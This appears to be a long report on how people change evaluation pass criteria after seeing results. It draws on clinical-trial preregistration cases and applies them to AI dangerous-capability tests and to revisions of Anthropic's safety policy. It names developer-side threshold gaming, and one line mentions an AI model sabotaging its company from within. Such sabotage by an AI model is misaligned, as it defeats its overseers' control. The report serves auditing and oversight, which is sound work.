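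The test also gives false alarms. If low scores are more common than high ones, more results will fall on the passing side of the band even if nobody has interfered. With enough data, even a natural split of 55 to 45 will look suspicious. The auditor can guard against this by running the same test at 15 and at 25, scores that don't decide whether a model passes. Bunching only at 20 is more suspicious, but it may still occur without a change to the criterion. A developer might keep removing hazardous knowledge from its model until the score drops to 19, and then stop. Or developers might publish their passes but not their failures, which misleads readers.

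Bunching will not appear if somebody moves the limit well beyond the model's score. A developer whose model scored 23 could raise the limit to 40, and the result would look like a comfortable pass.

### Unusual and missing cut-offs

An odd-looking limit is another possible trace of an undeclared change. If the limit is 24 on a test where the model scored 23, a reader may wonder why it is not 20 or 25. There may be a good reason, as with the preregistered limit of 13 for the 100-question test, which looks odd until the developer shows the calculation behind it. Chance can also produce an unusual cut-off without any intention to mislead. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cut-off on the depression questionnaire that Levis and colleagues studied ranged from 2 to 21.

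A missing result can be a sign of selective reporting, especially when a test has a standard cut-off. The standard cut-off for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is 10, so readers should be suspicious if a study omits the result at 10. For the Edinburgh scale for depression after childbirth (EPDS), researchers commonly use anything from 10 to 13, so a missing result at 11 means little. Neupane, Levis and colleagues (2020) compared the two scales in *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies of the PHQ-9 and EPDS* because the amount of bias may depend on whether a standard exists.

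An impossible result revealed selective reporting of cut-offs in studies of the PHQ-9 questionnaire. When a questionnaire's cut-off rises, it flags fewer people, so its sensitivity can only fall or stay the same. But the plan for a larger study, *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, points out that sensitivity rose with the cut-off in a 2012 analysis that combined published PHQ-9 studies. This could not have happened if every study had reported every cut-off.

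Selective reporting can make a questionnaire's sensitivity appear to rise with the cut-off, as two invented studies with equal numbers of depressed patients show. In the first, the questionnaire works poorly, catching 80 per cent of them at a cut-off of 8 and 50 per cent at 12. In the second, it works well, catching 95 and 85 per cent. If the researchers publish only the result at 8 from the first study and only the result at 12 from the second, sensitivity appears to rise from 80 to 85 per cent. With all four results, average sensitivity falls from 87.5 to 67.5 per cent.

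Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2016), in *Selective cutoff reporting in studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, looked for results that published studies had left out by using individual patients' data, which can be used to calculate accuracy at every cut-off. The full paper, published in 2017, used data from 13 of the 16 studies in the earlier analysis. Eleven of the 13 had published a result for the standard cut-off of 10, while between three and six had published one for each other cut-off. The published and complete figures for sensitivity were similar at 10 but differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at other cut-offs. Researchers tended to report lower cut-offs when the questionnaire had performed poorly at 10, and higher ones when it had performed well.

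This method is much stronger than looking for bunching, because it recovers the results the researchers did not choose. It works on a single study and needs no assumption about how results would be distributed without selective reporting. But it requires the raw data, and it shows only that the reporting was selective, not why. A researcher who reported the cut-off that worked best in her patients may have thought this was helpful.

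### Comparing documents by machine

Comparing plans with papers is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. Holst and colleagues have automated the retrieval of old registry versions. RegCheck, a tool by the psychologist Jamie Cummins and colleagues, uses a language model to find the passages in a registration and a paper that concern the same point. It shows them side by side, and the user decides whether they match.

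There are good reasons to keep a person involved. A program's accuracy on this task is measured by its agreement with human reviewers, who themselves disagree about many trials. A program that matched one reviewer 75 per cent of the time might be doing about as well as a second reviewer would.

If undeclared changes were rare, most warnings from even an accurate program could be false alarms. Suppose the program catches 90 per cent of changes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of unchanged documents. Among 1,000 trials of which 230 had a major change, it would flag 207 of those and 77 others, so about three in four warnings would be right. If only 20 of 1,000 evaluation reports had a moved threshold, it would flag 18 of them and 98 with unchanged thresholds, so about five in six warnings would be wrong. The program would still cut the number of reports a person needs to read from 1,000 to 116.

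The hepatitis C example is a fair test for any such program because the words "week 4" match. A program also needs to detect when the plan covers everything except the claim that matters, as happened in a prominent paper about preregistration.

### The retracted paper on replicability

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had each discovered new effects and repeated one another's experiments, with large samples and preregistered plans. About 86 per cent of the attempts to replicate 16 findings succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues presented this as evidence that rigorous methods, including preregistration, make findings more reliable.

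Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's public records. The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments, but the two critics could find no preregistration of the analysis behind the claim in the title, although the paper said there was one. They also argued that the project had originally set out to study the tendency of effects to shrink when scientists repeat an experiment.

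The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited untrue statements about preregistration, the choice of measures and analyses by people who already knew the data, misstatements about what the project had set out to test, and incomplete reporting. Protzko and colleagues accepted the retraction because the paper had wrongly said that the whole project was preregistered, but they disagreed with the other criticisms.

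The replications themselves may well be sound, and the dispute is mainly about what the paper could claim from them. Several of its authors were leading advocates of preregistration, and the paper had passed peer review. Two people found the problem because the records were public and they looked for the plan that belonged to the main claim. An auditor who only counted registered plans would have missed it, because there were plenty.

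### Auditing an AI evaluation report

Someone checking an AI developer's evaluation report can use the same methods, starting with the documents and then asking for raw data.

1. Write down each part of the pass criterion that the report used, from the measure to the consequence, and mark any part that the report does not give.
2. Collect every earlier statement of the criterion, including old versions of the developer's policy, reports on previous models, registry entries, sealed plans and copies that third parties hold. Use saved copies from a web archive instead of the developer's current page, and note what proves the date of each.
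3. Have two people who do not know the score compare the parts separately. For each part they answer "same", "changed and declared", "changed and not declared" or "impossible to tell", and the auditor publishes how often they agreed.
4. Ask for a log of every run, and for the date on which anyone who could influence the criterion first learned something about the results. A change before that date was not retroactive.
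5. Obtain the marks for each question and recalculate the verdict under the earliest criterion. Print it next to the developer's verdict.
6. Send the findings to the developer, correct any mistakes, and publish its reply along with the comparison.

Suppose a developer reports that its model got 19 of 96 questions right and passed, since the limit is 20. That limit matches the policy the developer published in March. But in an archived copy of the plan, the test has 100 questions, and the report doesn't account for the other four. According to the log, the developer dropped them two days after the first full run.

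The marks show that the model had answered all four correctly, so its original score was 23 and it had failed. If the developer had dropped four questions without regard to the model's answers, the chance that all four would be correct ones is

C(23, 4) / C(100, 4) = 0.23 per cent,

or about 1 in 440. That does not prove bad faith. Badly written questions are sometimes the ones that give away the answer, in which case a model would tend to get them right. The auditor should therefore ask whether the developer checked all 100 questions or only the 23 that counted against it, and have an outside expert look at the four. Even if all four were flawed, the report should have declared the change and given both scores.

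An auditor without the run log or the marks can complete only the first three steps. For many reports, the auditor will have to answer "impossible to tell" for most comparisons, because nobody outside the company has an earlier version of the criterion. Those answers need their own column in the results, because counting them as "same" would give a developer that never writes anything down a cleaner record than one that publishes its plan and departs from it once.

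## When a criterion may be changed

An auditor may be able to show that a developer dropped four questions after learning the score. The questions could still have been flawed, in which case the developer may have been right to drop them. The argument for holding to the original criterion anyway has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who know the result tend to change the criterion in ways that depend on it.
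2. Readers cannot see how much the change depended on the result.
3. So a pass under the changed criterion is weaker evidence than a pass under the original one.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Dekkers and colleagues found five changed non-inferiority margins, four of which had become wider. But only half of the changed outcomes that Stoll and colleagues could classify in Covid-19 trials favoured the trial's reported result. The premise also doesn't apply to people who change a criterion without knowing the result.

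The second premise is true of most published reports, but a developer can make it false by publishing the mark for every question. Anyone can then apply the original criterion, and the developer's motives matter much less.

How much the evidence weakens depends on what the reader knows. Suppose she knows only that a model passed the 100-question test, and wants to know whether its true rate is 22 per cent or a harmless 10 per cent. If the limit was fixed at 20 beforehand, the 22 per cent model passes 27.8 per cent of the time and the 10 per cent model almost always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is the harmless one by about 3.6. If the developer could raise the limit as far as 25, the 22 per cent model passes 73.2 per cent of the time, and a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.4.

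A reader who knows the score can ignore the limit. A score of 23 is

(0.22 / 0.10)^23 × (0.78 / 0.90)^77 ≈ 1,200

times as likely from the 22 per cent model as from the 10 per cent one, so it points strongly to the dangerous model even if the developer reports a pass.

### Does timing matter if the theory is good?

Some psychologists doubt that it matters when researchers choose a criterion. In 2019 Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues circulated a paper called "Preregistration is redundant, at best", which they later published as *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They reject the strong case for preregistration, that it solves statistical problems such as the growing risk of a false positive when researchers run many tests. They also reject the weak case, that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a test can distinguish a true theory from a false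 one only if its statistical model matches the theory, and that registering a plan does not improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead to better theories.

The objection that preregistration cannot fix a bad test and is unnecessary for a good one is serious when applied to AI testing. If the 100 questions had little to do with making a weapon, we could learn nothing about danger from a pass, no matter when the limit was set. If the questions measured the danger exactly, and scientists had established that it begins at 20 correct answers, nobody could reasonably defend a limit of 25, either before or after the results.

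Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, explain that by "redundant" they meant that preregistration is not a sign of good science. That seems right, and it applies to a developer that points to a timestamp as proof of a sound evaluation. But most real tests are neither worthless nor perfect. No theory shows that the danger starts at 20 correct answers rather than 22 or 25, so several limits are defensible, and a developer that has seen its score can choose the one that suits it. The date on which the limit was set therefore matters more when theory is weak. The blog post *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration as "harm reduction", which fits this situation.

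The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the psychologist Daniël Lakens give the more developed reply. Researchers used to defend preregistration as a way to separate confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones, but Rubin (2025) points out that this distinction has no agreed formal definition. Lakens instead uses Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is a test that would probably have shown a claim to be false if it were false. On this account, preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was. Mayo supports Lakens's argument in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), and welcomes that the social sciences have borrowed preregistration from medical trials.

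With a fixed limit of 20, the test would catch the 22 per cent model 72 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent if the limit could move to 25. The questions and the theory behind them are the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge how hard the test was to pass without knowing when the developer chose the limit. Making a test severe does not resolve the complaint about irrelevant questions, because a severe test can still measure the wrong thing.

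Some work cannot follow a plan. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who builds computer models of the mind explains that while building a model she has no analysis plan to register and only the vaguest idea of the final result. A developer searching for the best way to prompt a new AI model is in a similar position, though it can still fix in advance the rule for releasing the model.

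A developer that cannot change its threshold later may set a loose one at the start. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but objects that it doesn't change scientists' incentives. The blog post *Preregistration is a floor not a ceiling* (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that settling on a defensible default analysis lets researchers put their effort into new ideas, so they must carry out the plan but may also do more.

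### Positive results in registered reports

Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

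Good hypotheses alone could hardly produce 96 per cent positive results. Psychologists often aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, and many of their studies fall short of that. Even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80 per cent of the studies that met this target would have positive results. There must therefore have been some selection in which studies were published or how they were analysed.

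The comparison cannot show how many failures were left out and how many were turned into successes. If the natural success rate were 44 per cent and ordinary journals differed only in leaving out failures, they would have to leave out about 97 per cent of them. If they instead published everything, researchers would have to turn 93 per cent of their failures into successes. Neither explanation is plausible alone, but a mixture could produce the gap. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both contributed to the gap.

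The two groups of researchers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Someone with a risky idea, or with doubts about a famous finding, has more to gain from a promise to publish whatever the result. A registered report combines that promise with a fixed plan, so the 52-point gap is not the effect of preregistration alone. A developer that fixed its pass criteria but published only its passes would have the fixed plan without the commitment to publish every result.

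### Reasons to depart from a plan

Even strong supporters of preregistration expect departures from it. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, describes following a plan perfectly as the exception, and warns that most departures go unreported or are reported unsystematically. Lakens (2024), in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, discusses five situations that may justify one. The 100-question test could run into all of them:

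- An unforeseen event: the search tool that the plan specifies shuts down during the week of the test.
- An error in the plan: a typing mistake makes 31 the highest passing score instead of 13.
- Missing information: the plan does not cover an answer that gives two methods, one right and one wrong.
- A false assumption that nobody tested: the limit assumes that the questions are independent, but 30 of them depend on the same fact.
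- A false supporting hypothesis: the developer took for granted that the biologists could recognise a correct answer, and they turn out to disagree on half.

Lakens asks researchers to consider how a departure from the plan affects both the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion, meaning whether the test supports it. A departure can increase validity and reduce severity. Removing a question with a wrong answer key makes the score a better measure of what the model knows, but if the developer looks for wrong keys only after the model fails, the test becomes less likely to catch a dangerous model. Reporting the departure does not fully solve this, because readers cannot calculate how often the developer would have made some departure if the score had been different.

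PsychArchives, a repository for psychology, sets out its rule in *Update your preregistration*. Until researchers have access to the data, they can submit a new version of their preregistration with a new timestamp, and the old one stays on record. After that, they report any change as a deviation. The rule works well if everyone agrees on when access began, but people disagreed about this in the dispute over PACE.

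### ACTT-1

ACTT-1 compared the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo in patients hospitalized with Covid-19. When the trial began on 21 February 2020, its main outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-step scale from recovery to death. According to an article in Physician's Weekly, the researchers changed the main outcome on 2 April to the time a patient took to recover, up to day 29.

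The trial's statisticians had proposed the change on 22 March, when 72 of the eventual 1,063 patients had joined. MDedge's *Outcomes Research in Review* reports that they did not know which patients were getting the drug and had seen no outcome data. They proposed it because doctors outside the trial had learned that Covid-19 often lasted longer than first thought. If many patients are still ill on day 15, a comparison on that day can miss the benefit of a drug that helps them recover on day 18.

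The independent monitoring board reviewed the data and shared its analysis on 27 April, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery*. By then the new outcome had been in force for more than three weeks. The researchers kept the old outcome as a key secondary one, as Wiki Journal Club's *ACTT-1* notes, and reported both. Patients on remdesivir recovered faster, and their odds of improvement on the original day-15 comparison were about 1.5 times as high (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 1.9).

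The remaining doubt is about blinding. First10EM's *Remdesivir the ACTT-1 trial* points out that European hospitals could not get a matching placebo and used salt water in an opaque bag, so some staff may have guessed who was getting the drug. But a doctor who guessed right about a few patients would have known very little about the trial's result, and the proposal did not come from the doctors. On the published account, the change was not retroactive, though the same amendment made for the same reason on 28 April would have been.

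### PACE

The PACE trial tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome on 641 patients. All received specialist medical care, and three of the four groups also received a therapy. The disputed therapies are cognitive behavioural therapy, which addresses patients' beliefs and fears about activity, and graded exercise. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated most of the outcomes themselves. Recovery was a secondary outcome, and the researchers loosened its definition between the 2007 protocol and the 2013 paper.

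| Part of the definition | Protocol | Published paper | Required to join the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0 to 100, high is good) | 85 or more | 60 or more | 65 or less |
| Fatigue (11 questions) | More fatigue than usual on 3 or fewer | 18 points or fewer out of 33 | More fatigue than usual on 6 or more |
| Overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" | No requirement |
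| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | Does not meet the trial's own definition in full, including both entry limits | Meets the trial's own definition |

The new limits overlap with the entry requirements. A patient could join with a function score of 65, fall to 60 over the year, and finish in the "normal range" for function. On the fatigue questionnaire, "more than usual" scores 2 points and "no more than usual" scores 1. Seven answers of "more than usual" and four of "no more than usual" total 18, so a patient could meet the new limit with more fatigue than she needed to join. To count as recovered, she also had to feel better overall and no longer fit the full diagnosis. But a function score of 60 was enough if her fatigue had improved.

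White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013), in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial*, reported that 22 per cent of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy and 22 per cent with graded exercise, compared with 7 per cent on medical care alone. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, applied a close approximation of the protocol's definition of recovery to data the university had released after a freedom of information request. They found recovery rates of 7 per cent with cognitive behavioural therapy, 4 per cent with graded exercise and 3 per cent with medical care alone, and the differences were not statistically significant.

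White and colleagues said they set new limits because a larger study of fatigue had appeared and because they thought about half of working-age people would score below 85 for function. They got the new function limit of 60 by subtracting one standard deviation, 24, from the average score in the adult population, 84. This method suits a bell-shaped distribution, but function scores are heavily skewed. In a sample that excluded people over 60 and people with significant illnesses, the median was 100. Wilshire and colleagues add that 60 is close to the average of 57 for patients with mild heart failure.

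The 2013 paper also cites its own result in support of the limits, because the 7 per cent who recovered on medical care alone matched the median recovery rate without treatment in earlier studies. Rates in those studies ranged from 0 to 48 per cent, so the match is weak support. Using the result to justify the limits also makes the choice of limit depend on the outcome. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, also defend the new definition partly because it gives rates closer to the literature and to their clinical experience. If a trial's criteria have to produce the expected rates, the trial cannot show that the expectation was wrong.

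Sharpe and colleagues also have better arguments. They specified the definitions before analysing recovery, and they say that every definition they tried favoured the two therapies. They add that the recovery rate with the therapies was about twice as high even in the reanalysis. The rounded rates support this for the two combined, though the ratio is 2.3 for cognitive behavioural therapy and only 1.3 for exercise. The lack of significance is also unsurprising, because a trial with about 160 patients in each group would detect a difference between true recovery rates of 3 and 7 per cent less than four times in ten. The reanalysis therefore shows that the trial provides no good evidence, under its original definition, that the therapies produce recovery, but it does not show that they fail to do so.

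The researchers have not said exactly when they changed the definition. Wilshire and colleagues date the change to more than a year after the trial ended and found no published evidence that the steering committee approved it. The team published its main results in 2011, using the same fatigue and function scales as the recovery definition. If the researchers changed the definition after that, they already knew which groups had done better, even though they had not yet counted recoveries. In a forum discussion, Wilshire (2018) thought this order of events probable but saw no concrete evidence that anyone had tried out the recovery data first.

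Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, trace the dispute to two views of a protocol. They regard it as a contract that researchers may break only in extremely unusual circumstances, and they think the PACE team treats it as a preliminary plan. But a contract has to be complete, and this protocol didn't say how to correct for the six comparisons it listed for improvement, the trial's main outcome. Under the original definition of improvement, the P-values are 0.015 for cognitive behavioural therapy and 0.010 for exercise. Both meet the threshold of 0.025 that results from correcting for two comparisons, as Sharpe and colleagues prefer, but neither meets the threshold of 0.008 for six. Each side chose its correction when the data were already available, and neither could settle the matter from the protocol alone.

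### Faulty instruments

A criterion may also need changing because the measuring instrument is wrong. METR's correction of 3 March 2026 is a clear example. METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task of length t as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. It should have chosen the h and β that best fit the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software also subtracted a penalty of β², which made every curve too flat. Strong models succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves reach 50 per cent only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve gets there later. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short.

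The analysts knew the results when they made this correction, and making it required familiarity with both the results and the code. But the reason for the correction applies to every model, and the correction raises some estimates and lowers others. METR also published the original and corrected estimates for all models.

The same post describes several choices that are not mistakes. Leaving out tasks whose text is public would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. If a developer had promised safeguards for any model with a horizon of 10 hours or more, Opus 4.6 would need them only if the public tasks counted. Neither version is an error, so the developer should choose between them before the test.

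The existing curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. When METR's analyst replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. That is a good reason to look for a better curve. One candidate, which gives all models the same steepness, best predicted results on tasks held out of the fit. A developer could use that kind of evidence to justify a new method because it does not depend on whether a particular model passes.

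Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected the questions in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores once people had checked them. The new version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. It kept the old version available.

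Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. A general rise is expected, because an error in the answer key usually causes correct answers to be marked wrong, and models seldom make the same error. Epoch announced the review before publishing the corrected scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders have a reason to want the old version for comparison.

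Correcting a benchmark can change what an existing limit means. Suppose a developer set a limit of 50 per cent on the old benchmark, and its new model's score rises from 45 to 58 when the answer keys are corrected. If the developer chose 50 because it considered a model that could solve half the problems dangerous, the model now fails. If it chose 50 because the most capable harmless models scored just below that, it needs to rescore those models on the corrected version to find where the limit belongs, and it should leave its new model out of that calculation.

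### Five questions about a change

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any change.

| Question | ACTT-1 | PACE recovery | METR's correction | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people deciding know the results? | No | Probably the main ones | Yes | Yes, the old scores |
| Does the reason hold whatever the result? | Yes | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| Would the opposite result have prompted the change? | Yes, since they knew no result | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
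| Did they report both versions? | Yes | No | Yes | They kept the old one available |
| Who approved it? | Approved as a protocol amendment | No published evidence of approval | METR itself | Epoch AI itself |

Even when the reason for a change is sound, the developer might not have made the change if the result had been the opposite. The four questions that the developer dropped would be just as badly written if the model had scored 15, but the developer would probably not have looked for them. It should therefore check all 100 questions.

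People who know the result can still get a judgement from someone who does not. The developer could mix the four suspect questions with 16 others and ask an outside expert, who has seen neither the score nor the model's answers, to pick out the flawed ones. If she picks the same four and no others, the case for dropping them is much stronger. If she finds six more flawed questions, the developer has to drop those as well.

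How much weight an approval deserves depends on the approver's independence and knowledge. Sharpe and colleagues say that the PACE trial's monitoring and steering committees approved the new scoring of the main outcomes, and that a British health research regulator confirmed this. Wilshire and Kindlon reply that committee approval cannot replace a scientific justification. They are right that approval doesn't make a bad reason good, but if a committee doesn't know the results, they can't have influenced its own decision.

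### When the questions give different answers

Sometimes only the results can reveal a danger. Suppose a model answers 9 of the 100 questions correctly, a score low enough to pass comfortably, but one of the biologists then notices that the 9 answers together describe a complete method for producing a toxin. Holding the model back would do badly on two of the questions for judging a change, because the developer knows the result and nobody would have proposed the change without seeing these answers. It would still be reckless to release the model because it passed.

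Under the plan for the 100-question test, release "may" go ahead after a pass, so the developer can delay it without changing the criterion or claiming that the model failed. It should report the pass, the score and the reason for the delay. The nine answers that fit together could be a coincidence, since the biologist might have noticed any of dozens of patterns. The developer could have someone write 30 new questions on that method, fix a limit for them, and then run the model again. This would delay the release by weeks, but the second result would be much better evidence than the pattern.

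A developer that wants to loosen its criterion can also use fresh questions, but they help less. Suppose that after a score of 23 the developer decides the limit should have been 25, and tests the model again on 100 new questions. The new test prevents the developer from fitting the limit to a lucky score. But a model with a true rate of 22 per cent would still pass 73 per cent of the time, because the new limit is looser for every model. The developer therefore needs an argument for 25 that would persuade someone who had never heard of the model.

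### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a criterion after seeing the results is logically as suspect as loosening it, because failing a limit that someone lowered to catch a particular model is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. If the highest passing score is 13, a harmless model with a true rate of 10 per cent passes 88 per cent of the time. If a regulator who wanted to stop the model could lower the highest passing score to 8 after seeing the result, the model would pass only 32 per cent of the time.

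Releasing a dangerous model and needlessly delaying a harmless one usually do different amounts of harm. If the first would do 50 times as much harm as the second, waiting is better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Tightening a threshold after the results then requires much less evidence than loosening one. A developer that loosens its own threshold also gains from the release, while outsiders bear most of the risk. European bank regulators act on similar reasoning when they scrutinise changes to a bank's risk model more closely if the changes lower its capital requirement than if they raise it.

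But the ratio of 50 is an assumption, and in other cases a late tightening does more harm than a late loosening. During an epidemic, a late tightening that keeps an effective drug from patients can kill more people than a late loosening that lets through a useless but harmless one. Also, if a regulator tightened the limit whenever a model passed, developers would have little reason to spend money on meeting it.

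A reasonable default for dangerous-capability evaluations is to apply a tighter limit immediately and a looser one only from the next model onwards. Corrections of errors are harder to fit into this rule, because they may happen to make passing either easier or harder. If release decisions had depended on the two AI measurements, METR's correction would have made it easier for recent models to pass, and Epoch AI's would have made it harder. A developer cannot reasonably keep using a number it knows is wrong just because the correct one is more convenient. It can apply the correction to every model it has tested, publish both sets of verdicts, and have an outsider confirm the error before releasing any model that failed under the old figure.

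## How AI developers have revised their safety thresholds

Published frontier safety policies leave a record of how developers change their own pass criteria. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies provide for their own revision. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

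### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

A typical policy describes a dangerous capability, explains how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability needs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assessed this by comparing what such people, given money and up to a year, could achieve with full use of the model and with the online resources of 2023. A model that crossed the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make it harder for users to misuse the model and for attackers to steal its weights.

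Anthropic set no score to separate passing from failing, and wrote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with organisations such as government safety institutes. If it could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, much as the plan for the 100-question test counts lost answers as correct.

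The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, had most of the power to apply these rules. They decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold, settled ambiguities in the policy, and proposed changes to it. The board of directors approved the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that could only advise. Directors are less involved in a launch than the staff who work on it, but they also have reasons to want it.

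Most policies set their thresholds in words. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. It also quotes Microsoft's view that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while people's understanding of the risks is still developing. Changes to qualitative thresholds are harder to audit, because a company can loosen one by rewording it, and the auditor has no numbers to compare.

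### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a change log with an entry for each version. The table shows four changes that affected the pass criterion or its consequence.

| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Stated reason | What Anthropic knew |
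|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | An argument, based on current tests, that the model is far from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | The results of a year of testing |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights | Theft by employees adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses | The first model to need ASL-3 was eight days from release |
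| 3.0, February 2026 | Training pauses if the required security is not ready | Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | One threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that merely keeps progress steady counts as "dramatic acceleration" | It does not count | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement | The log gives no measurements |

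In its 2024 revision, Anthropic deliberately moved away from preregistration. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. That is a good reason not to fix every question and prompt in advance, but a weaker reason not to fix what result would count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's (2026) update page for the policy also lists four ways the company broke its own rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one domain to provide the required safety buffer. The buffer was supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a threshold. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains in efficiency.

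Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. The new rules would therefore have permitted two of the four lapses. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and argued that the short interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Outsiders can assess that argument only because Anthropic disclosed the lapses.

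According to another entry in the change log, Anthropic used version 2.1, in March 2025, to drop its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. The commitment would have fixed part of the criterion before the models it applied to existed. Anthropic considered it needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In the shorter summary of version 2.1 on its update page, Anthropic called the changes "minor updates" and did not mention the dropped commitment.

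### The insider exclusion

ASL-3 security protects a model's weights against theft, including by some of the company's own employees. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, covered only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from employees with no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access. This definition depends on access, not skill, so it includes junior engineers who can request access.

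The main text of both versions includes "internal employees" in its list of attackers. The change was in a footnote to those two words, so someone who compared only the main text would have missed it.

On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established this.

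Anthropic disclosed the change on its update page, where it described it as "a minor revision", and gave its reasons in its change log. It said the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The few employees capable of theft would add little to the risk. For automated AI research, the danger at that level was mostly that a model would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft. None of these reasons depends on how Opus 4 scored. Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get the access needed to steal the model, and that a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

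Anthropic revised the insider rule in the last eight days before Opus 4 came out, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. The launch came 611 days after the first version of the policy, so a revision made on a random day in that period would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of falling in the last eight days. But there could be an innocent reason for the link with the launch. Engineers read a security standard most closely when they have to implement it, and that is when they find requirements that make little sense.

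Anthropic kept the weapons threshold the same but loosened the requirements for models that cross it. The change was retroactive if anyone who influenced it had heard how Opus 4 was doing in its tests, as is likely so soon before a release. Anthropic could have applied the new footnote only from the next model, but if its controls did not yet meet the older wording, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or admit to breaking its own policy.

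### The pledge to pause

In Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, the company would pause the training until that security was in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

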